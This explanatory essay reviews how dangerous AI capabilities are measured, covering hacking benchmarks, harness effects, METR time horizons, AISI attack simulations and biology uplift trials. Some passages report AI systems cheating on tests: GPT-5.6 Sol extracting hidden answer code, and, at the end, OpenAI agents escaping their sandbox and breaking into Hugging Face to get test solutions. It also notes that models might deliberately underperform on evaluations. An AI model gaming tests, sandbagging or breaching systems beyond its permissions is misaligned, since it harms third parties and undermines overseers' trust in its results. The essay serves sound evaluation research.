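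AISLE, a company that sells security software, responded within two days. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that small, cheap models that anyone can download had recovered much of the same analysis. Stanislav Fort, the company's founder, took flaws that Anthropic had used as examples, isolated the relevant code and asked other models to assess it. All eight models found the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Their results differed sharply on a subtler OpenBSD flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full published explanation.

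A third test used a short piece of code that looks dangerous but is harmless as written. Several small models recognised this, while many larger commercial ones raised a false alarm. After a reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in code where it had been repaired, Fort added a fourth test on the repaired version. Five models took all four:

| Model | Harmless code that looks dangerous | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw (Fort's grade) | Repaired FreeBSD code, correct out of 3 runs |
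|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Wrong | Found | A+ | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Right | Found | C | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | Right | Found | A− | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Right | Found | B− | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | Right | Found | F | 2 |

Fort concluded that there is "no stable best model across cybersecurity tasks". In the table, a model's result on one task poorly predicted its result on another. Qwen3 32B rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw correctly but declared the OpenBSD code sound. GPT-OSS-120b did best on the hardest flaw but failed the exercise that Fort considered trivial.

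But each column rests on a single piece of code, and rankings from single questions change even when one model is better overall. Suppose one model solves 80% of security problems and another solves 60%, independently of each other. When only one of them solves a problem, it will be the weaker model 27% of the time. A lasting difference between models would show up only over many problems of each kind. The FreeBSD column cannot rank the models at all, because they all passed.

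### Finding a flaw and finding it unaided

The main objection to the comparison is that Fort had already done much of the searching. Large software projects can contain hundreds of thousands of files, but he gave his models the relevant function and some background about it. Fort says that these were not tests of unaided discovery. He argues that a well-designed system would narrow the search the same way before using a model, but his experiment started after that step.

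Models that find real flaws can also raise many false alarms. Six models found the real flaw in all 18 runs on the original FreeBSD code. When given the repaired code three times each, they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs. If a model with those rates checked 1,000 functions, one of which had a flaw, it would report the real flaw and about 666 false ones. Any given report would have about a 0.15% chance of being correct, barely better than the 0.1% chance for a function picked at random.

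The models may raise far fewer false alarms on ordinary code, since repaired code closely resembles the flawed original and Fort's prompts encouraged them to look for problems. GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes on the repaired code but raised a false alarm on the harmless example. Fort accepts that most of the models would overwhelm software maintainers with false reports, and he takes this as support for his view that the surrounding system matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, just as Anthropic has one in presenting its model as exceptional.

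The experiment also did not test whether the models could exploit what they found. Fort asked them how someone might do it, and they gave plausible answers, but nobody tried them out. None of the models found the solution Mythos used for the hardest part of the FreeBSD attack. Fort suggests that Mythos may be ahead in this kind of invention, and predicts that the gap will narrow once other models have tools to work with. The tests are even weaker evidence of whether the other models could take over whole networks, as Mythos has done in simulations.

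A second company, Vidoc Security, tried two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a coding agent. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it in all three. Both models succeeded every time on a flaw in another program that let a forged certificate pass as genuine. The gap between two leading models can therefore vary widely from flaw to flaw, though two examples are too few to show which model is better at this work. The Decoder says both companies leave open whether Mythos is better at building working exploits.

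So the small models' overall scores would have poorly predicted their performance on the FreeBSD flaw, where a stronger model had no room to do better. Overall ability may still better predict whether a system can find flaws unaided and build working attacks, which require getting many steps right in a row. A single cybersecurity score would average over these tasks and could also hide unusually strong performance on one of them.

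A user can also combine models. Fort divides security work into searching the code, spotting the flaw, checking that it is real, and repairing or exploiting it, and AISLE uses whichever model is best at each step. If eight models had the same overall ability and independent strengths, the best of them at any one step would be about 0.6 standard deviations above the typical model when r is 0.9, and about 1.0 when r is 0.7. Attackers could do the same, but like Gans's traveller they would first have to learn where each model is reliable.

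## Why a test can miss the strongest performance

Testing a model directly on a hazardous task avoids inferring its ability from an overall score, but the result still depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best. A model that breaks into a test computer clearly has the ability, but one that fails may lack it or may have been given unclear instructions, denied a tool it needed or stopped too early. A test therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

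*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker overwrite parts of a computer's memory. After Project Naptime put different software around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The original score had understated what the model could do by a factor of 20.

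### Two harnesses, one model

A model's harness is the software around it that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on the games that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had mistaken for Tetris and Breakout, which come without instructions. In the Standard harness, used for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history of a long game. GPT-6 Astra's best scores, both from the same day in September 2026, were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

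Those two scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model generates before each move. The full results separate the two influences:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
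| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Switching from the Standard harness to the other one raised Astra's score by 36 points at "max" effort and 45 points at "high". A tester who had only the Standard harness and ran it at "max" might have concluded that Astra's limit was a little over 60%. With the other harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". A bigger budget doesn't explain the better results, because the runs at "max" cost about $17,000 with the other harness and $26,000 with the Standard one.

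The scores compare the number of moves a model needs with the number people need, rather than measuring the share of games solved. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, even though people can solve all the games.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar experiment from July, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it off, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's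 results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

ARC Prize has good reason to keep the Standard harness, since it wants to compare models under the same conditions. But someone judging danger needs to know what a model can do with the best harness an attacker could get. In this case, an attacker would not have needed much skill, because OpenAI offers both settings to developers and recommends them.

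Comparing scores from different harnesses can also make progress look faster than it is. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but the mixed comparison overstated it by 37 points.

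### Instructions, training and computing time

Incomplete instructions can also hold a model back. In ARC-AGI-3, nobody tells the model how it is scored, so it has less reason to avoid wasted moves. Neither comparison of harnesses tested whether explaining the scoring would help.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the testing organisation tries to catch such problems. The testers first run a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a harness that suits it, and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run it on a separate, larger set and check afterwards whether it had enough tokens, the pieces of text it reads and generates, to finish the work.

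A developer's safety training can hide an ability as well, because a model that refuses to answer scores no better than one that doesn't know. Refusals are probably why Kimi-K2-Thinking did worse than guessing on questions about weapons. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving testers models without safety training, or letting them train a model further on the dangerous task. But further training needs examples, and people can't supply examples of a kind of software flaw they haven't discovered, so this method is least useful for abilities that go beyond what people can do.

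In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes between two kinds of models. Some improve with extra computing only up to the most they used per task in training, while others keep improving beyond it. He calls the second pattern "compute extrapolation" and thinks it makes testing for dangerous capabilities much harder. If a model improves with every increase in spending, a test that spends $100 per task reveals little about what an attacker could get for $10,000. Tillman presents this as his current belief, and he expects the effect to grow as developers get better at managing long tasks and running many copies of a model together.

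### Trying again

An attacker can also simply repeat the attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a success rate of 2%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. After 35 attempts, at least one success is more likely than not.

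A short test would probably miss an ability like this. METR normally runs each task six times. A model with a 2% success rate fails all six runs 89% of the time, and the testers then record a rate of zero.

The formula overstates the benefit of trying again if attempts fail for the same reason. Suppose a model's average success rate on 100 tasks is 2%. If it has a 2% chance on every task, it will solve about 87 of them when given 100 attempts at each. If it always solves two tasks and cannot do the other 98, it will still solve only two.

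METR found that on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it instead had a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would solve 99.9% of them within ten attempts. Retrying can't help with tasks that are beyond the model, but a handful of runs isn't enough to distinguish those from tasks with a 2% success rate.

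Extra attempts are also useless to someone who can't tell which one worked. With a 2% success rate, the first success takes 50 attempts on average. For many software exploits, a program can check each attempt in seconds, so 50 attempts cost little more than the computing. If checking each attempt took a laboratory experiment costing $10,000 (a figure chosen for illustration), the average cost would be $500,000. Someone with no way to check would have to pick an answer blindly, with a 2% chance that it works.

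An unreliable check is not much better than none. If it catches every success but also passes 10% of the failures, 100 attempts will produce about two real successes and ten false ones. A low success rate is therefore more worrying in hacking, where success is easier to check, than in work with pathogens. But an attacker may not get many attempts at a live network, because a failure can alert the defenders.

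### Time horizons

A success rate means little unless we know how hard the tasks were. METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person, then estimates how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

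METR (2026), in a March note on its methods, gives the curve behind these estimates. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for p = 0.8 gives

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

The gap between the two horizons therefore depends entirely on the slope. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours:

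| Slope β | 80% horizon | Chance of success on a 48-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 hours | 6% |
| 1 | 3 hours | 20% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 hours | 30% |

The last row is close to METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. A company that wants to hand over work without checking it needs the 80% horizon or a stricter one. An attacker who can easily recognise success may be satisfied with a 30% chance, in which case even the 50% horizon understates the length of task they could use the model for. None of METR's roughly 230 tasks is longer than 30 hours, so the figures for a 48-hour task are extrapolations.

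A model's failures on very easy tasks can raise METR's estimate of its success rate on long ones. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if it had solved every task under 15 minutes, though it had actually failed some. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The easy failures make the curve slope more gently, so the estimated success rate stays higher on long tasks. People who see a model fail an easy question, by contrast, tend to lower their opinion of it on hard ones.

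Both horizons also come from the same curve, so they are not separate measurements. METR (2026) explains in a January note on the method's limits that there are too few tasks to fit each end of the curve on its own. The confidence intervals have usually extended by a factor of about two in each direction, and by more for the latest models.

The choice of task matters even more. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research work. It estimates Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A horizon measured on software is therefore a better guide to hacking than to laboratory work, and an average across all these tasks would not describe any of them well.

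### When a model cheats

In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated cheating, which means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness (METR, 2026). In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

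METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it left them out, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what the model can do.

Counting it as a success when a model reads a hidden answer would exaggerate the model's programming ability, because the model hasn't shown that it could write the program itself. Counting it as a failure may underestimate that ability, because nobody knows whether the model could have solved the task honestly. The cheating is also evidence about a hazardous ability that the test was not scoring, because the model found weaknesses in software and used them.

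METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research work. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also reviewed the post before publication, under a confidentiality agreement. METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

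METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. It published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This account is second-hand and has no confidence interval, so it only roughly indicates how far the horizon has moved since June.

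### A moving lower bound

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) mathematically model how far test results might lag behind a system's real abilities. They place danger on a single scale and assume that the true level, y, rises as AI improves. Each test can detect an ability at a particular level, but may miss it. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test has detected something. Because the model has no false alarms, this estimate is never above the true level.

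The sensitivity of the tests, k, is the rate at which they detect abilities per unit of danger. If k is the same at every level, the estimate is on average about 1/k below the truth, except near the bottom of the scale. The chance that the tests have failed to notice that a system is past a danger threshold y* is

e^(−k(y − y*))

Suppose the threshold is 5 and the system has reached 10. If k is 0.5, the estimate is about 2 units too low on average, and the chance of missing the crossing is e^(−2.5), or 8%. If k is 2, the estimate is half a unit too low on average, and the chance of a miss is negligible.

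Bova and colleagues then let the sensitivity drop to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if testers had not yet built tests for more dangerous systems. The chance of a miss at level 10 rises to about 41% for the weaker tests and 9% for the stronger ones. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real tests, but they show how quickly a good set of tests can become inadequate when systems pass the levels it was built for. If testers look only for the most severe dangers, however, they won't notice the crossing until a system reaches the level of those tests. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the effort between severe dangers and those just beyond the current estimate.

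A single scale describes jagged systems poorly because a model could be at level 8 in hacking and level 3 in biology. Testers would need a separate set of tests for each hazardous ability, which would leave less effort for each. If sensitivity is proportional to effort, splitting a total sensitivity of 2 among ten abilities leaves 0.2 for each. The chance of missing a particular crossing at level 10 then rises from almost nothing to 37%.

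The model also treats misses at different levels of danger as independent, but testers often use one harness for all their tests. If that harness discards the AI system's reasoning, as in OpenAI's experiment, many tests could miss an ability for the same reason. Adding more tests of the same kind would then help less than the formula suggests.

### What a failed test can establish

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, because no method can show that the testers have drawn out its best performance. A new harness or more training might let the model succeed where every earlier attempt had failed. A model that can do only parts of a dangerous task might also learn the missing parts from material in its prompt.

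A failed test is still evidence that a model lacks an ability, but its strength depends on how likely the test was to detect that ability. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. A failure lowers that chance only to 41% if their test would detect the ability 30% of the time, but to about 5% if it would detect it 95% of the time. It is hard for testers to know which kind of test they have. A tester who saw GPT-4 Turbo exploit 5% of the buffer overflows could easily have believed the test was good.

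Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing could in principle be enough to assess the risk of people misusing a model. Testers only have to find everything an attacker could get the model to do, and they can have advantages over attackers, such as access to versions of the model without safeguards. But they lose those advantages if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) or someone steals them. Testers are also more likely to outdo an amateur than a government with its own specialists, whose abilities are secret.

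Barnett and Thiergart consider it much harder to find the strongest performance of an AI system that acts on its own, because the system might use its abilities better than any tester did. It might also deliberately do badly on a test, and the result would then reveal little about its real ability.

Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that tests can give reliable warning of future abilities. They point out that the simpler abilities developers often look for as early signs could appear at the same time as the dangerous ones, or after them. Uneven abilities make this concern more serious. Bhatia's network solved thoroughly scrambled puzzles but failed on one that was a single move from the end, so anyone who expected it to master easy puzzles first would have recognized its ability on hard ones too late.

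### Scores that are too high

Tests can also overstate a model's ability when its training data contains the questions or answers, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a model could solve 40% of a benchmark's questions without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to 30%. If the memorised questions are as hard as the rest, it will score 58%. Its apparent peak may then disappear on new questions. Bova and colleagues' lower bound depends on the rule that a success proves an ability, which doesn't hold for contaminated tests.

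METR checked for contamination by recalculating its horizons without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than about 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR thinks the higher scores were legitimate, even though the drop looks like a sign of contamination. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a small set of AI research problems, and Opus 4.6 is good at similar problems elsewhere. Anthropic also said that it had not trained on the public tasks. If METR is right, removing the public tasks to avoid inflated scores also removed some of the model's strongest real performance.

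A faulty task can raise scores by revealing the answer or lower them by rejecting correct answers. METR notes that broken tasks could cap a benchmark's scores at 98%. Every model's estimated 99% time horizon, the length of task it can complete 99% of the time, would then be zero.

An error-free test can still overstate how useful a model is in practice. According to METR, developers can train models on almost any task that a program can grade, so scores on such tasks tend to exceed performance on real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this gap is large and growing. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, which show that the length of task models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam is a commentator relying on company data, and the slow growth could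 partly reflect how staff choose and describe their everyday tasks.

METR's new tasks also suggest that models' judgement lags behind their other skills. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A high score on tasks with automatic checks may therefore be good evidence that a model can write a working exploit, but it is weaker evidence that the model can choose a target, plan a long operation or decide what to do when the plan goes wrong.

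## How a strong ability does or does not lead to harm

A harmful plan usually takes many steps, so a system can be excellent at one dangerous task and still be unable to carry out an attack. For instance, someone who wants to steal data from a company's network has to find a way in, obtain passwords, move from one computer to the next and copy the data out. A model that is very good at finding a way in but can't obtain passwords will get no further on its own.

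A model that is good at some steps of a harmful task might still be safe because it can't do others. This holds only if the task can't be done without those steps and nobody does them for the model.

### Chains, routes and helpers

If every step of a plan is necessary and the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that the plan works is the product of the chances for the steps:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

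Two hypothetical systems attempt a four-step plan. One has a 70% chance of success at each step. The other is jagged, with chances of 99%, 99%, 72% and 10%, which also average 70%.

| | Smooth system | Jagged system |
|---|---|---|
| The system does all four steps | 24% | 7% |
| A person does the fourth step, with a 90% chance of success | 31% | 64% |
| The system's best step is enough by itself | 70% | 99% |

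The jagged system is less dangerous than the smooth one when each works alone. This holds for any numbers with the same average, because the product of the steps' success rates is highest when all the steps are equally reliable. But once a person takes over the fourth step, the jagged system is about twice as likely to succeed as the smooth one. If one ability is enough to cause the harm, the danger depends only on the system's strongest ability.

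The first row describes autonomous action, in which the system carries out the whole plan itself. The second describes misuse, in which a person uses the system to cause harm and can decide which steps to leave to it. A valley can therefore hinder autonomous action but do nothing to prevent misuse.

Having several routes to the same goal also helps an attacker. Someone breaking into a network needs only one way in, and if ten independent routes each have a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 40%. The calculation is the same for repeated attempts at one task.

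*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the image of a ladder leading to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group. Their money, expertise, equipment and contacts already form part of the ladder, and AI adds some of the missing rungs. A model that explains uranium enrichment doesn't supply centrifuges, so it is of little use to an ordinary person who wants a nuclear weapon, but it could be more useful to a state that already has a nuclear industry.

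Assessors seldom know every route to a harm or all the steps involved. They may feel safe because a model lacks an ability they consider essential, when an attacker could do without it. They may also be alarmed by a model that would fail at a step nobody thought to test. So even an accurate list of a system's strengths and weaknesses isn't enough to show how dangerous it is.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

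The best evidence on long chains comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It built a simulated attack called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to gain control of an entire corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

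If we assume that all 32 steps are equally hard and independent, we can work out how reliable the model must be at each one. For the first version of Mythos Preview,

p³² = 0.3, so p = 0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963

For the newer version, p is 0.6^(1/32), or about 0.984. An improvement of about two percentage points per step was therefore enough to double the completion rate. In a longer attack, the same improvement would make an even bigger difference:

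| Reliability at each step | Finishes 10 steps | Finishes 32 steps | Finishes 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 3% | 0.003% |
| 96.3% | 69% | 30% | 2% |
| 98.4% | 85% | 60% | 20% |

The improvement looks small because it is expressed as a success rate. The failure rate per step fell by more than half, from 3.7% to 1.6%. Even so, someone testing isolated steps would need about 900 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a person who used both versions for everyday work might well notice no change.

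The per-step figures depend on how we divide up the attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the 32 steps as grouped into nine milestones. If the milestones were equally hard and independent, the reliability at each would be 87% for the first version and 94% for the newer one. If one step accounted for all the difficulty, the reliability at that step would be 30% and 60%, respectively.

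Some steps appear to be much harder than others. If the steps come in order and are equally hard, a model that completes 16 on average should finish the whole attack about 22% of the time. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten attempts, which would happen by chance only about 9% of the time. Mythos Preview's seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18 steps, compared with the 12 expected if all steps were equally hard. Both results would make sense if the hardest steps came late in the attack, but ten attempts per model are too few to be sure.

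If so, the danger could grow suddenly. A model that always fails at the same step halfway through an attack might start finishing attacks as soon as it, or a person helping it, can do that step.

Ten attempts are also too few to be confident that the newer Mythos Preview is better at this simulation. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of at least three successes would appear more than a third of the time. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", is evidence that the newer version had improved. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete this attack, which focuses on technology that controls industrial equipment. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

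AISI warned against concluding from the April failure that the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that were also part of the simulation. A failure early in a chain of steps gives little evidence about the model's ability at the later ones.

These results show that the model could complete the attack without help between steps, but not that it would start one without being told to, because AISI instructed it to attack and gave it access to the network. The simulations also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

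Long chains also help defenders, because each step gives them another chance to notice the intruder. If, for illustration, they had a 5% chance of detecting each step, an attacker would get through all 32 steps undetected 19% of the time. A model that finishes 60% of its attempts in an undefended network would then succeed in about 12%.

### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

Hacking takes place entirely on computers, so a model can in principle do every step itself. Work with pathogens requires materials, equipment and someone to carry out the experiments, so the main question about current models is whether their expert knowledge can make up for a lack of training in someone who wants to misuse them.

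The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well people and models can work out what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. In METR (2026), a researcher reflecting on a laboratory trial he helped run notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

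The test does not include explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses part of it to assess a new model, describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. A high score therefore indicates knowledge, which is one part of what such misuse requires.

Some of a model's knowledge may be lost when a person has to use it. Hindustan Times reports that novices who took the test with AI's help scored 28%, more than the experts but about half as much as the latest models working alone. The novices used older models, so this gap overstates the loss, but a novice with access to a model still doesn't perform as well as the model does alone.

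AI can help novices a good deal when the task is to write a plan. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for one virology procedure if they used AI as well as the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of people succeeded without AI, about 54% would succeed with it.

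In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether such help carries over to practical work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One could use the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, then up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks.

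The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus, though none involved a dangerous virus. The main measure was how many people completed all three of the tasks that made up the core sequence. Of the 77 participants with AI, 4 (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without it. The difference was well within what chance would produce.

### What the trial could have detected

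The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect, because far fewer people completed the core sequence than the researchers or outside forecasters had expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. After the trial, they calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%.

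The researchers also combined the results from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. The combined estimate suggests that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI slightly lowering the success rate, making no difference or more than doubling it. For the core sequence as a whole, the same method gives an estimate of 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

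There were other signs of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and on average they succeeded about six days earlier. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Getting further along the chain could matter to someone with more than eight weeks, even though it didn't lead more people to finish within the trial.

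Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had AI came to think it was less helpful, while those who didn't became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach some hands-on skills better than written instructions.

They also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The models are now more than a year old, the participants were novices, and better software might have helped them get more from the models. But in other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require participants to combine the results into one continuous process.

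### Finding the broken link

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, show that the novices' lack of practical skill in applying the models' knowledge only partly explains the trial's result. They re-examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, together with colleagues at the research institute RAND and at SecureBio, the organisation behind the virology test.

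In one of the three core tasks, participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing any practical work, a problem that a computer can solve. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them completed the task, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and their notebooks showed that they had then used the wrong ones.

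The corrected figures form a chain:

| Stage | People | Share of those at the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to AI | 77 | |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used suitable materials and a suitable method | 29 | 48% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

More people failed at the choice than at the practical work. This was partly because the models often gave wrong advice, even though benchmarks suggested they were strong in this area. A benchmark question supplies the relevant facts in an expert's words, but a novice asking a model may leave out something important or not realise that the answer is wrong.

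Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poor prompts better. If better advice had raised the share of people making a suitable choice from 48% to 95%, and the shares at the other two stages had stayed the same, about 24 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at practical work. It also covers only one of the core tasks, and the other two would still limit how many people completed the whole sequence.

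It is therefore still unknown whether newer models would help novices complete more laboratory work. The reanalysis tested the models' advice, but nobody used that advice in a laboratory. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues treated a trial with more advanced models as future work. Until there is one, the 2025 trial is the best direct evidence, but it is weak evidence about current models.

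Researchers also disagree about how much practical skill misuse requires. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity specialists count too heavily on would-be attackers being inexperienced, since the simplest form of misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The 2025 trial offers some support, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be harder. But about 93% of the group without AI did not complete the core sequence, so learning one basic skill was a poor predictor of completing the whole sequence.

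### When an expert supplies the missing step

An attempt to cause harm with AI can fail at the most steps when the user is a novice. A trained scientist can notice bad advice, ask better questions and do the practical work. The 2025 trial included no experts, so it did not measure how much AI would help someone who is skilled where the model is weak.

CSIS gives an example from legitimate research reported in August 2026. Scientists used specialised models to design thousands of possible genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The models could not make or test anything, but the project succeeded because the researchers had the skill and equipment to find the few good designs.

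One narrow strength was enough in this example because people did everything else. The work took expert researchers and a well-equipped laboratory, which limits what the example implies about misuse. CSIS concludes that such work gives little reason to think a malicious novice could soon do the same, but that AI may strengthen a capable laboratory or a technically skilled insider.

Available evidence suggests that AI helps more with tasks on a computer than with physical ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, contrasts the 2025 trial with a study in which novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those using only the internet on a range of written biology tasks. The review adds that the benefit may depend on how much users already know. An ability with a given benchmark score could therefore be decisive for one person and almost useless to another.

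### Strong skill with poor judgement

A valley in a system's abilities might prevent harm, but a lack of judgement can also cause it. Morris and colleagues call this the "Golem Problem", after the creature of Jewish legend that carries out its orders without understanding them. They mean a system that has superhuman skill in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to use it safely. Such a system might pursue a narrowly defined goal without anticipating the consequences.

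In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. According to CSIS, which follows OpenAI's preliminary account, the agents used a previously unknown flaw to get out of their isolated environment and reach the internet.

Like the simulated attack, the intrusion was a chain of steps. The agents gave themselves wider access rights, moved from one system to another and broke into the infrastructure behind Hugging Face's live service, all to obtain the test's solutions. This took exceptional skill, but a sensible person would have seen that no test score could justify the intrusion.

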